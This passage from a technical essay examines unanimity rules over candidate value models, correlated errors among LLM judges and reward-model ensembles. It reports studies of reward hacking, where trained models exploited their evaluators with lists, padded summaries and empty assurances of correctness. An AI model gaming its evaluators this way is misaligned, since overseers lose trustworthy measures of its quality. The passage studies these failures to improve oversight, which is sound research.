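**Annotators who disagree.** Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. Two developers each ask three randomly chosen people and train on the majority's choice. The developers will record opposite preferences about 46% of the time, even though both sampled the same population. Larger samples would make the recorded majority more consistent, but 40% of people would still prefer B.

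An ordinary reward model's scores don't show which questions divided people. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the majority choices in MultiPref, the response it scored higher got an average probability of 80% on diverging pairs and 79% on pairs where annotators agreed. Accurate models that differ only because of underspecification should agree on familiar cases, so a split between models on familiar pairs that matches a division among annotators is a sign of real disagreement. If each of the opposing views belongs in the admissible set, a unanimity rule will stall on some of these familiar cases too.

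Models may also disagree because the written specifications that some companies train them to follow are vague or contradictory. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested whether five OpenAI models followed the company's published specification. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each response complied, and one of these judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed together on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. More varied responses should make it likelier that at least one is acceptable, so the researchers take the higher rate as evidence of a fault in the specification. Its principles sometimes conflict. When a request is risky, for example, refusing it may violate the instruction to assume good intentions, while fulfilling it may violate a safety rule.

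The three judges often disagreed about what the specification required, with any two giving the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of responses. Still, difficult requests might cause both disagreement and violations even if the specification had no flaws, and the five models differ in size and training. The researchers did not rewrite the specification and train new models, which would have been a more direct test.

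Vague instructions resemble underspecification, because several readings fit the same text just as several models fit the same data. Vague instructions are easier to fix, though, because the people who wrote them can say which reading they meant.

In the happiness example, Alexander argues that there may be no fact about how to weight satisfaction against positive emotion, because nobody knows how to put the two on a common scale. Even giving them equal weight would require such a scale. Alexander treats this as a problem for people who think that morality depends on human conceptions of it. People who believe in independent moral facts can hold that one of the answers is correct.

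No experiment can prove that a question has no answer, because people may also fail to agree on a hard question that has one. Agreement after discussion would be more informative, because it would suggest that the original data had underspecified the answer by leaving out something people could supply.

### The guarantee when no candidate is true

A unanimity rule never makes things worse if the admissible set contains the true value function. The guarantee also holds under the weaker assumption that the true function $v^*$ is a weighted average of the candidates, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If every candidate scores action $a$ above the status quo $a_0$, so does their average. In the two-feature example, the guarantee therefore holds for every true weight between 0 and 1, even if the set contains only the candidates at $w=0$ and $w=1$.

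The guarantee can also survive if the true function is merely close to one of the candidates. Suppose that for some candidate $v$, the scores of $v$ and $v^*$ never differ by more than $\delta$. Then

$$v^*(a) - v^*(a_0) \ge v(a) - v(a_0) - 2\delta$$

An action is therefore safe if every candidate gives it a gain of more than $2\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the gain must exceed 1 point. But the designer now needs scores on a common scale and has to know how large the error can be on novel cases. A small error on familiar cases doesn't guarantee a small error on novel ones.

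If there is no true value function, the rule can guarantee only that the system never acts against any view in the set. That may be a good reason for people with different values to accept the system, but it does not make the system's decisions correct, and the guarantee does not cover people whose views the designer left out.

The guarantee fails completely if the true function depends on a feature that every candidate omits. In the two-feature example, a plan that makes people healthier and more satisfied but abolishes elections would pass at every weight from 0 to 1, because no candidate includes a term for elections.

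## Agreement that comes from shared error

The candidates can all be wrong together even when the designer has not left out a feature such as elections. The designer may have found only a small part of the Rashomon set, missing the models that would have disagreed. Training may also push every model towards the same answer on novel cases, even though the data allow others. Either way, the system acts on the candidates' agreement, which is poor evidence that they are right.

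### What a few training runs miss

To find out how much a sample misses, researchers need a class of models for which they can list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists it for decision trees and compares it with the output of common methods for generating many good trees. On the small Monk2 dataset, the full search took 46 seconds to find about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score. One standard sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and others found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods scored too poorly to belong to the set.

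These counts may exaggerate the problem, because many trees make nearly the same predictions. Sampling also works well if the sample comes from the whole set. In the same paper, a random quarter of the set was usually enough to recover the range of each feature's importance across good trees. But a designer who retrains a model with new seeds is not sampling at random from the whole set.

For neural networks, *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compares three ways of finding members of the Rashomon set. The first retrains the network with new seeds, and the second applies dropout to a trained network to produce many variants. The third and slowest adjusts the weights to push the prediction for a case towards each possible answer, as far as the tolerance allows. On bank marketing and mammography datasets, retraining found almost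 no ambiguity, while dropout found a lot at the same loss. The slowest method found the most conflict.

No method of sampling a Rashomon set is best for every model. Retraining and dropout did about equally well for logistic regression, but dropout may do worse than retraining for very large networks because its variants stay close to the original model. Apicella and colleagues call any such sample an "empirical Rashomon set" because it contains only models that the chosen training procedures can reach.

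A unanimity rule based only on the retrained mammography networks would rarely abstain, even if retraining never found the correct model.

### Why separate training runs make the same mistake

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and sometimes learn only those. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with artificial data. In one dataset, a straight line through a single feature separates the two classes fairly well. Other features predict the class better but are more complex, with the two classes alternating in seven bands. Networks trained independently all relied on the simple feature and misclassified the same cases, so combining them did not help. In another dataset, where all the useful features were equally simple, different starting weights led networks to rely on different features, and combining the networks improved accuracy.

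Training with new seeds may therefore expose a choice between two features only if both are about equally easy to learn. In the earlier example, where accurate summaries tend to be longer, length is easier to detect than accuracy, so every reward model might learn to reward length even if a model that checked the facts would fit the preferences better. That error would come from training, whereas the skin-cancer classifier's error came from its data, on which the most accurate model had to use the ink marks.

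Models can also share what they learned before preference training, such as the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

### Habits that every reward model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even among reward models with different pretraining seeds. They used reinforcement learning to train language models against individual reward models and against the average score of five. They then looked for ways the outputs had drifted far from the preference data.

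- **Assistant replies.** About 8% of the replies in the preference data contained lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the group and for three of its members.
- **Reddit summaries.** Training against the group doubled the length of the summaries and also doubled the amount of text they copied from the post. The summaries that annotators preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
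- **News summaries.** When the reward was for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and the share of numbers in them fell rapidly. This happened with every member of the group.

These failures probably have different causes. A summary without numbers cannot get a number wrong, so the models that judged consistency were correct to score such summaries highly on that measure, but none of them scored how informative a summary was. Annotators slightly favoured longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. The preference data show no preference for lists, so the models' preference for them must come from elsewhere, perhaps pretraining. Only three of the five members showed it so strongly, so giving each member a veto might have limited it.

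Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles of networks represent uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. This can make a unanimity rule fail. If five reward models each add between 0.1 and 0.3 points for every ten extra words, their bonuses for a summary that is 500 words too long range from 5 to 15 points. The gap between their bonuses widens as the summary grows, but all five still score the longer version higher. A unanimity rule depends only on the direction of the change in score, so it would accept the longer version.

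A separate evaluator may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues graded the outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and also with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further training made the outputs worse than the larger reward model did.

### Splitting the error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection a group of judges provides when part of their error is common to all. A judge is any model that scores responses. In the simplest version, the score that judge $j$ gives a response is

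$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges make and $u_j$ is an error of judge $j$ alone. The errors average zero across responses and are independent of one another. If $J$ judges average their scores, their individual errors partly cancel but the shared one does not:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

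Let $\sigma^2$ be the error variance of a single judge and $\rho$ the correlation between two judges' errors. The shared part then has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the individual part $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\big(1 + (J-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The group is therefore worth only

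$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than $1/\rho$, which is 2.

Disagreement measures only the individual part. If $D$ is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, its expected value is $\frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u)$, which does not depend on $c$. Here are two groups of ten judges, each with a total error variance of 1 per judge:

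| Group | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Group B disagrees nine times as much as group A, but its average score is far more accurate. A designer who chose the group with less disagreement would get the less accurate average.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

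It might seem that a clever enough analysis of the scores could separate quality from shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function $h$ that averages zero across responses, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores do not change:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

Suppose every judge gives a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The answers may deserve those scores, or the long answer may deserve 6 and the short one 8, with every judge overrating the long answer by 2 points and underrating the short one by 2. Both explanations predict the same scores but imply opposite rankings of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar argument about goals and biases, where a change in one can always be offset by a change in the other.

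A designer can find the shared error only with outside evidence of quality, such as a verified answer to a mathematics problem, or an assumption about what the error looks like. Using a stronger model as the measure of quality only partly solves the problem. If that model's own errors have variance $\tau^2$ and are independent of the judges' errors, they add exactly $\tau^2$ to the apparent shared variance, because every judge seems to be wrong whenever the stronger model is. Two outside measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but such measures are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab scored responses to open-ended prompts with reward models from two different families, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.21.

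### How search exploits the error

An error that is harmless in an average response may matter a great deal in a selected one. Suppose a system draws $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. It tends to pick a response that the judges overrate. Let $z_k$ be the average error on response $k$, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any positive $\lambda$,

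$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$. The judges therefore overrate the selected response by an expected amount of at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

apart from any constant that they add to every response to the prompt. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the $K$ responses is at most twice that.

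The bound grows slowly with the number of responses. For a single judge with $v = 1$, it is 2.6 points for 32 responses and 5.3 for a million. Adding judges lowers the bound little once the shared error dominates. With 32 responses and a correlation of 0.5, ten judges lower it from 2.6 to 1.95, and an unlimited number would lower it to 1.86.

Best-of-n can meet the conditions of the proof, but reinforcement learning often will not, because the language model changes in response to earlier scores and may start producing outputs on which the judges' errors are larger or all in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to adaptive searches, but only if the errors stay within the same limits at every step. The lists and overlong summaries suggest that this assumption can fail.

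### Results with real judges

In one test, Afrin and Shihab combined up to four reward models from three families to select the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single reward model, they reduced the overrating of selected responses by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but they reduced the quality gap between the selected response and the best available one by only 10% and 16%. These figures are approximate because another reward model measured quality.

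Another test used arithmetic problems with known answers and a weak language model that solved only 3% of them in a single attempt. For each of 120 test problems, five judges scored 32 attempts, and the attempt with the highest average score was selected. The selected attempt was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct attempt. Five judges did better than one by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Ranking attempts by the lowest of the five scores, so that a low score from any judge counts heavily against an attempt, produced 10.8%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from the result using the average.

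Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper limit on the panel's error without assuming anything like a normal distribution. They estimated it from 80 pairs of responses to the arithmetic problems. In all 855 combinations of judges, methods and search sizes, the limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They would have needed about 100,000 pairs to get a useful limit.

### Correlated errors across language models

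Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choices among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between them.

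The comparison with random choice overstates the case a little, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not explain much of this trend.

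Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement between models on wrong answers. When the key is wrong, accurate models agree on the right answer and the benchmark counts it as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model, asked to grade answers without a key, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). For each of the nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

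*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$ to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether one implied or contradicted the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that divided people. But nine judges were also equivalent to only two when comparing chatbot responses from RewardBench.

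Two other studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on preference data and found that the full set provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth 1.08 independent ones, and thirty from different models would be worth only 1.65. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

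### A mixed panel that still failed

Unlike these surveys, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) involved a system trained to get a high score from its evaluator. A language model with 4 billion parameters solved grade-school arithmetic problems, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" At first this worked nearly as well as training with the correct answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

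Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators from different model families and averaged their log-probabilities, so that a very low probability from any one evaluator would sharply lower the result. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, an ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed. The language model had found phrases that led most of the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability.

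Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that a group of judges needs outside evidence to detect an error they share. Arithmetic problems have verified answers that can serve as this evidence, but disputed questions about values may not.

### Safer unanimity means fewer decisions

A new candidate can only add vetoes. It may block a bad action that all the others endorsed, or a good one. How often it does each depends on how much its errors overlap with the others'.

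Suppose each candidate's estimate of an action's gain has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often ten candidates would all endorse an action.

| True gain | One candidate | Ten, correlation 0.9 | Ten, correlation 0.5 | Ten, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 46% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 9% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 16% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.000001% |

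Ten nearly identical candidates approve most good actions but also 6% of the harmful ones. Ten independent candidates almost never approve a harmful action, but they block 82% of the good ones. At a correlation of 0.5, all ten approve a worthless action exactly one time in eleven, and reducing this to one time in 100 would take about 100 candidates.

Kohli's panel shows the same trade-off in real data. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Requiring unanimity raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over a majority vote but left two-thirds of the pairs undecided. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been more reliable but rare, with all nine judges right together on only about 3% of the pairs.

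Liu uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model in a group gives the same wrong answer. For Kohli's panel it was 2.9%. Requiring more agreement from the same judges cannot lower this rate, because they already agree completely on those cases. Lowering it requires a different judge or outside evidence.

A designer can widen the set by adding another seed of the same base model, which will probably reduce coverage only slightly but catch few shared errors. The designer could instead try to include the whole Rashomon set of a very flexible model class. If elections never varied in the training data, that set contains models that assign elections positive, zero and negative value. It would therefore block a plan to restore elections as well as a plan to abolish them.

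## Ways to act when the candidates disagree

When a unanimity rule blocks too many actions, a designer can combine the candidates' scores less strictly, collect more evidence or change the candidates themselves. Each option has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the protection that unanimity gave.

### Weaker ways of combining scores

Suppose each score measures an action's gain over the status quo, and the system acts if the combined score is above zero. Taking the minimum is then the same as requiring unanimity, because the lowest score is positive only if all of them are. The table compares this rule with four others for a set of three candidates.

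| Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9, 8, −0.1 | 5.6 | 8 | 1.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| 9, −8, 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −6.3 | −23.4 | −8 |
| 1, 1, 13 | 5 | 1 | −0.7 | −11 | 1 |

The mean accepts all four proposals. It gives the highest expected gain if exactly one candidate is correct and all are equally likely to be the correct one, but a single candidate that greatly overrates an action can cause it to be accepted. With three candidates, the median amounts to a majority vote, so it accepts the third proposal despite the score of −8.

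The two rules that subtract a penalty for spread are sometimes stricter than unanimity. Both reject the last proposal, which every candidate endorses, because one candidate scores it far higher than the others do. The variance penalty also depends on the units of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the penalty by 100.

Ranking responses to a prompt by their minimum or median score can also go wrong, because each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant. If one model's scores are all 100 points below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the other models have no influence. The constants don't affect how the mean ranks the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues added their training penalty to prevent this problem with minimums and medians.

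Experimental results differ on how much a conservative rule helps. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, labelling the training pairs and later judging the results, so the researchers could measure "true" quality. They trained groups of five smaller reward models that differed only in their seeds, and in some experiments reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

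With these noisy labels, picking the response with the highest mean score eventually led to worse choices as the number of responses grew, up to 12,500. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, these two conservative rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the same decline, which noticeably reduced performance.

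Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained their reward models on human preferences, found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other rules. Those rules differed little from one another, though the mean was usually at or near the top. The choice of models to combine made a clearer difference. When the largest reward models selected summaries, the chosen summary beat the original language model's output 90% of the time with five models that had different pretraining, 87.3% with five that had the same pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model. These rates may be too high because the judge was trained on the same preferences.

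Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, while real annotators often err in the same direction, such as towards longer answers, and no way of combining scores removes an error that every candidate shares. Coste and colleagues also searched over many more responses, 12,500 compared with at most 64. Model size may also matter. Their main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues also found that conservative rules did slightly better than the mean for summaries when the reward models were small. In their arithmetic test, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, including one that weighted judges by the correlations between their errors, and none selected detectably more correct answers than the plain mean.

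### Averaging the models themselves

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the networks' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained language model, with different data orders and training settings, and then set each weight to its average across the models:

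$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$, and $M$ is the number of models. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

Averaging the models' weights works because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from their common starting point. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, because the same weight can play a different role in each. Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged model ranked pairs at least as accurately as the original models did on average. They argue that averaging weights also reduces the effect of wrong labels, because each training run memorises those labels differently and averaging mostly preserves what the runs have in common.

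A language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Another language model both supplied the labels and judged the outputs, so the result does not measure how often people would have preferred the first model's outputs. It is also not comparable with the win rates above, which are measured against a language model before any optimisation.

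WARM produces a single network that returns a single score, so the disagreement among candidates is lost and no individual candidate can be used as a veto. It also needs models with shared pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from models with different pretraining.

### When caution backfires

Developers can also leave the scores alone and keep the language model close to its original behaviour, hoping it will then exploit fewer of the reward model's errors. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three copies of a language model on preferences, each with a different penalty for departing from its original behaviour, then trained each copy further against a group of three reward models. Their measure of damage grows when reward rises more than arithmetic accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It was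 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The copies with stronger penalties in the first stage also had stronger ones in the second, so the experiment does not show which stage was responsible. Sahoo and colleagues think that a strong penalty makes outputs less varied, but their derivation implies the opposite, and the measured variety was almost identical in all three copies. They also did not test the minimum or any other conservative way of combining scores.

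### Asking people about disputed cases

Disagreement can help a designer decide what to ask people. The designer has every candidate predict the answers to a pool of unlabelled cases, then sends annotators the case on which the predictions vary most. The designer either discards the candidates that contradict the annotators' answer or retrains all the candidates with the new label, then repeats the process. If each answer eliminates half of the candidates, ten questions reduce a thousand candidates to about one.

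In the two-feature example, the policy under which everyone reports perfect satisfaction but has no welfare gets a score of $10w$. If people's scores have a typical error of 1 point, one answer about this policy determines the weight to within about 0.1. One answer about a familiar case with a gap of 0.1 determines it only to within about 10, so matching that precision would take about 10,000 such cases.

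This approach keeps the unanimity rule's guarantee as long as the answers are correct, because a correct answer never eliminates the true candidate. But the system has to wait for the answers, and a wrong one can permanently eliminate the true candidate.

Requesting labels where reward models disagree has had disappointing results. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built a group of reward models from one pretrained language model. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and learned from a different random half of the data. For each of 4,096 labels, an algorithm drew 16 comparisons of summaries at random and requested the label for the one on which the models' predictions varied most. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection methods did no better.

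Gleave and Irving checked whether the disagreement itself was uninformative by replacing the annotators with a model trained on the full dataset. This model gave them the exact probability of every label, so they could calculate how wrong the group was about each comparison. The rank correlation between the group's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36 and rose modestly with the number and size of the models.

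They suspect that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They cite earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, in which a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of the tasks. Noisy labels are another likely cause. One of the unsuccessful methods selected the comparisons where a model was least sure which summary people would prefer. People disagree about many of those comparisons, so one more label adds little information.

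The negative result also concerns familiar cases, since the questions and the test comparisons came from the same collection of Reddit summaries. When a unanimity rule stalls, the answers needed are about novel cases. Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs of summaries might be more informative than those in the dataset.

Afrin and Shihab tried selection by disagreement in a small pilot study. They trained one copy of a language model on preferences about prompts on which several judges disagreed, and another on preferences about the same number of randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge then scored both. Across three pairs of training runs, selection by disagreement raised the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three pairs could hardly have given a conclusive result, because all three differences would have the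 same sign 25% of the time even if the method had no effect.

The labels in the pilot came from the judges' average score, not from people. Such labels can correct one judge's individual errors, but they add no outside information about what people want, so the study did not test whether asking people would help.

Some disputes would remain even with perfect answers, because comparisons of a given kind leave some ambiguities open no matter how many are collected. Asking only about cases where the candidates disagree also misses any mistake they all share. A designer can partly make up for this by using some of the questions on randomly chosen cases where the candidates agree.

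### Training models to differ

A designer can also look for disagreement instead of relying on different seeds to produce it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label every training photograph correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The method trains one model of each kind, then uses a photograph of a cow in the desert to choose between them.

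It starts with labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the new setting. A single neural network has several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i K(f_i)$$

The first term is the loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled cases, which keeps every head accurate there. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled cases, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The third discourages a head from giving nearly the same answer to every new case. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

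Lee and colleagues reward heads for giving statistically independent answers on the new cases. Independence is a better sign that the heads use different features than opposite answers are, because a head that always contradicts another may rely on exactly the same feature. The method can find a complex feature that ordinary training runs miss because they all settle on a simpler one. In a test with points on a plane, 20 heads learned straight-line boundaries that covered the full range consistent with the data.

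The designer then ranks the new cases by how much the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few and keeps the head that gets most of them right. When a misleading feature matched the correct answer in every training case, this method with four labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128. It needs so few labels because the designer uses them only to choose between existing heads. Even if annotators are right only 70% of the time, 15 labels give the designer a 95% chance of picking the better of two heads, provided the heads give opposite answers to every selected case. But if annotators are usually wrong about such cases, more labels make the designer more likely to pick the worse head.

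Lee and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, not reward models. A developer could apply the method to a reward model by using responses from a language model trained with reinforcement learning as the unlabelled cases. But the developer has to know roughly what the novel cases will look like, because the heads will not learn to differ about elections, for example, if no unlabelled case involves a change to elections.

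If the designer keeps only one head, the others can no longer veto an action, and the chosen head may only be the best of a bad group. A more cautious designer could keep every head consistent with the new labels and apply the unanimity rule to those. They would probably catch more errors than models that differ only in their seeds.

### Editing the candidates until they agree

If two models give very different probabilities for the same group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about that group on average. With labels for some of the cases, a designer can find out which one and correct it. Haghighat and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called pairwise reconciliation:

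1. Find the two models that disagree most on a set of labelled validation cases.
2. Collect the cases on which one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a chosen amount.
3. Identify the model with the larger average squared error on those cases.
4. Move that model's predictions there towards the recorded answers and the average prediction of all the models, and keep the change only if it reduces the error.
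5. Make the same change to new cases on which these two models disagree in the same direction.

The procedure then returns to the first step, until the models nearly agree or no further change helps. Suppose model A gives a group of loan applicants an 80% chance of repaying and model B gives them 40%. In fact 50% repaid, and the average prediction of all the models was 60%. Model A has the larger error, so its predictions for the group are corrected. If the recorded answers and the average prediction count equally, those predictions fall by 25 points, to 55%.

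Haghighat and colleagues tested reconciliation with groups of 25 models on four datasets about income, repeat offending, moving house and travel time. They counted two models as disagreeing about a person if their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. Reconciliation reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8%. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of averaging the original predictions.

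Agreement improved far more than correctness. Measured against the recorded outcomes of similar people, the error of the final predictions fell by only 1% to 5%. A second method, local patching, adjusts each model separately when its errors on similar validation cases are mostly in one direction. Local patching reduced this error by 6% to 14% but removed much less of the disagreement, between 19% and 40%.

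A third method, outlier correction, changes a recorded answer if the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. That is reasonable when the answer is probably a clerical mistake. For value models it could be dangerous, because the original answer might be the only evidence of an error that all the models share.

A unanimity rule would give an answer more often after reconciliation, but its answers would deserve less trust. The designer has edited the models to agree, so their agreement no longer provides separate evidence. The corrections also come from labelled validation cases, and a correction learned on familiar cases may be wrong for novel ones.

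### Permitting whatever some candidate endorses

The opposite of requiring unanimity is to permit any action that at least one candidate would choose. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* with a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to imitate an optimal policy for completing five jobs. Of these, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five.

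Gross and colleagues chose five of the 82 that relied on the input features to different degrees. They call these five a Rashomon set, a stricter use of the term that requires identical behaviour, not just similar loss. They then increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
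| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best use of the permitted actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majority voting did as well as the best policy up to seven jobs. With eight jobs, majority voting always failed, while policy 2 sometimes succeeded. It was possible to complete even ten jobs every time by taking, at each step, an action that at least one of the five policies chose, although no single policy could do this alone.

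A set of permitted actions does not determine which one to take. Gross and colleagues found the successful route with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a stated goal from an exact description of the environment. They gave it the goal of completing every job and the rules of the taxi world. Limiting it to the permitted actions reduced the number of states it had to examine from 72,064 to 6,209. But those actions also allowed complete failure, since policy 1 takes only permitted actions and never completes seven jobs.

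The taxi policies disagreed about how to reach a known goal, but value models disagree about the goal itself, so a model checker would have no settled goal to check against. A system could still permit any action that at least one value model scores above the status quo. If the true value function is in the set, this rule never blocks a real improvement, but it may permit much harm. If the set contains both a reward function and its opposite, the rule permits every action that the function scores differently from the status quo. A designer could use the rule to discard actions that no candidate endorses and leave the choice among the rest to a person.
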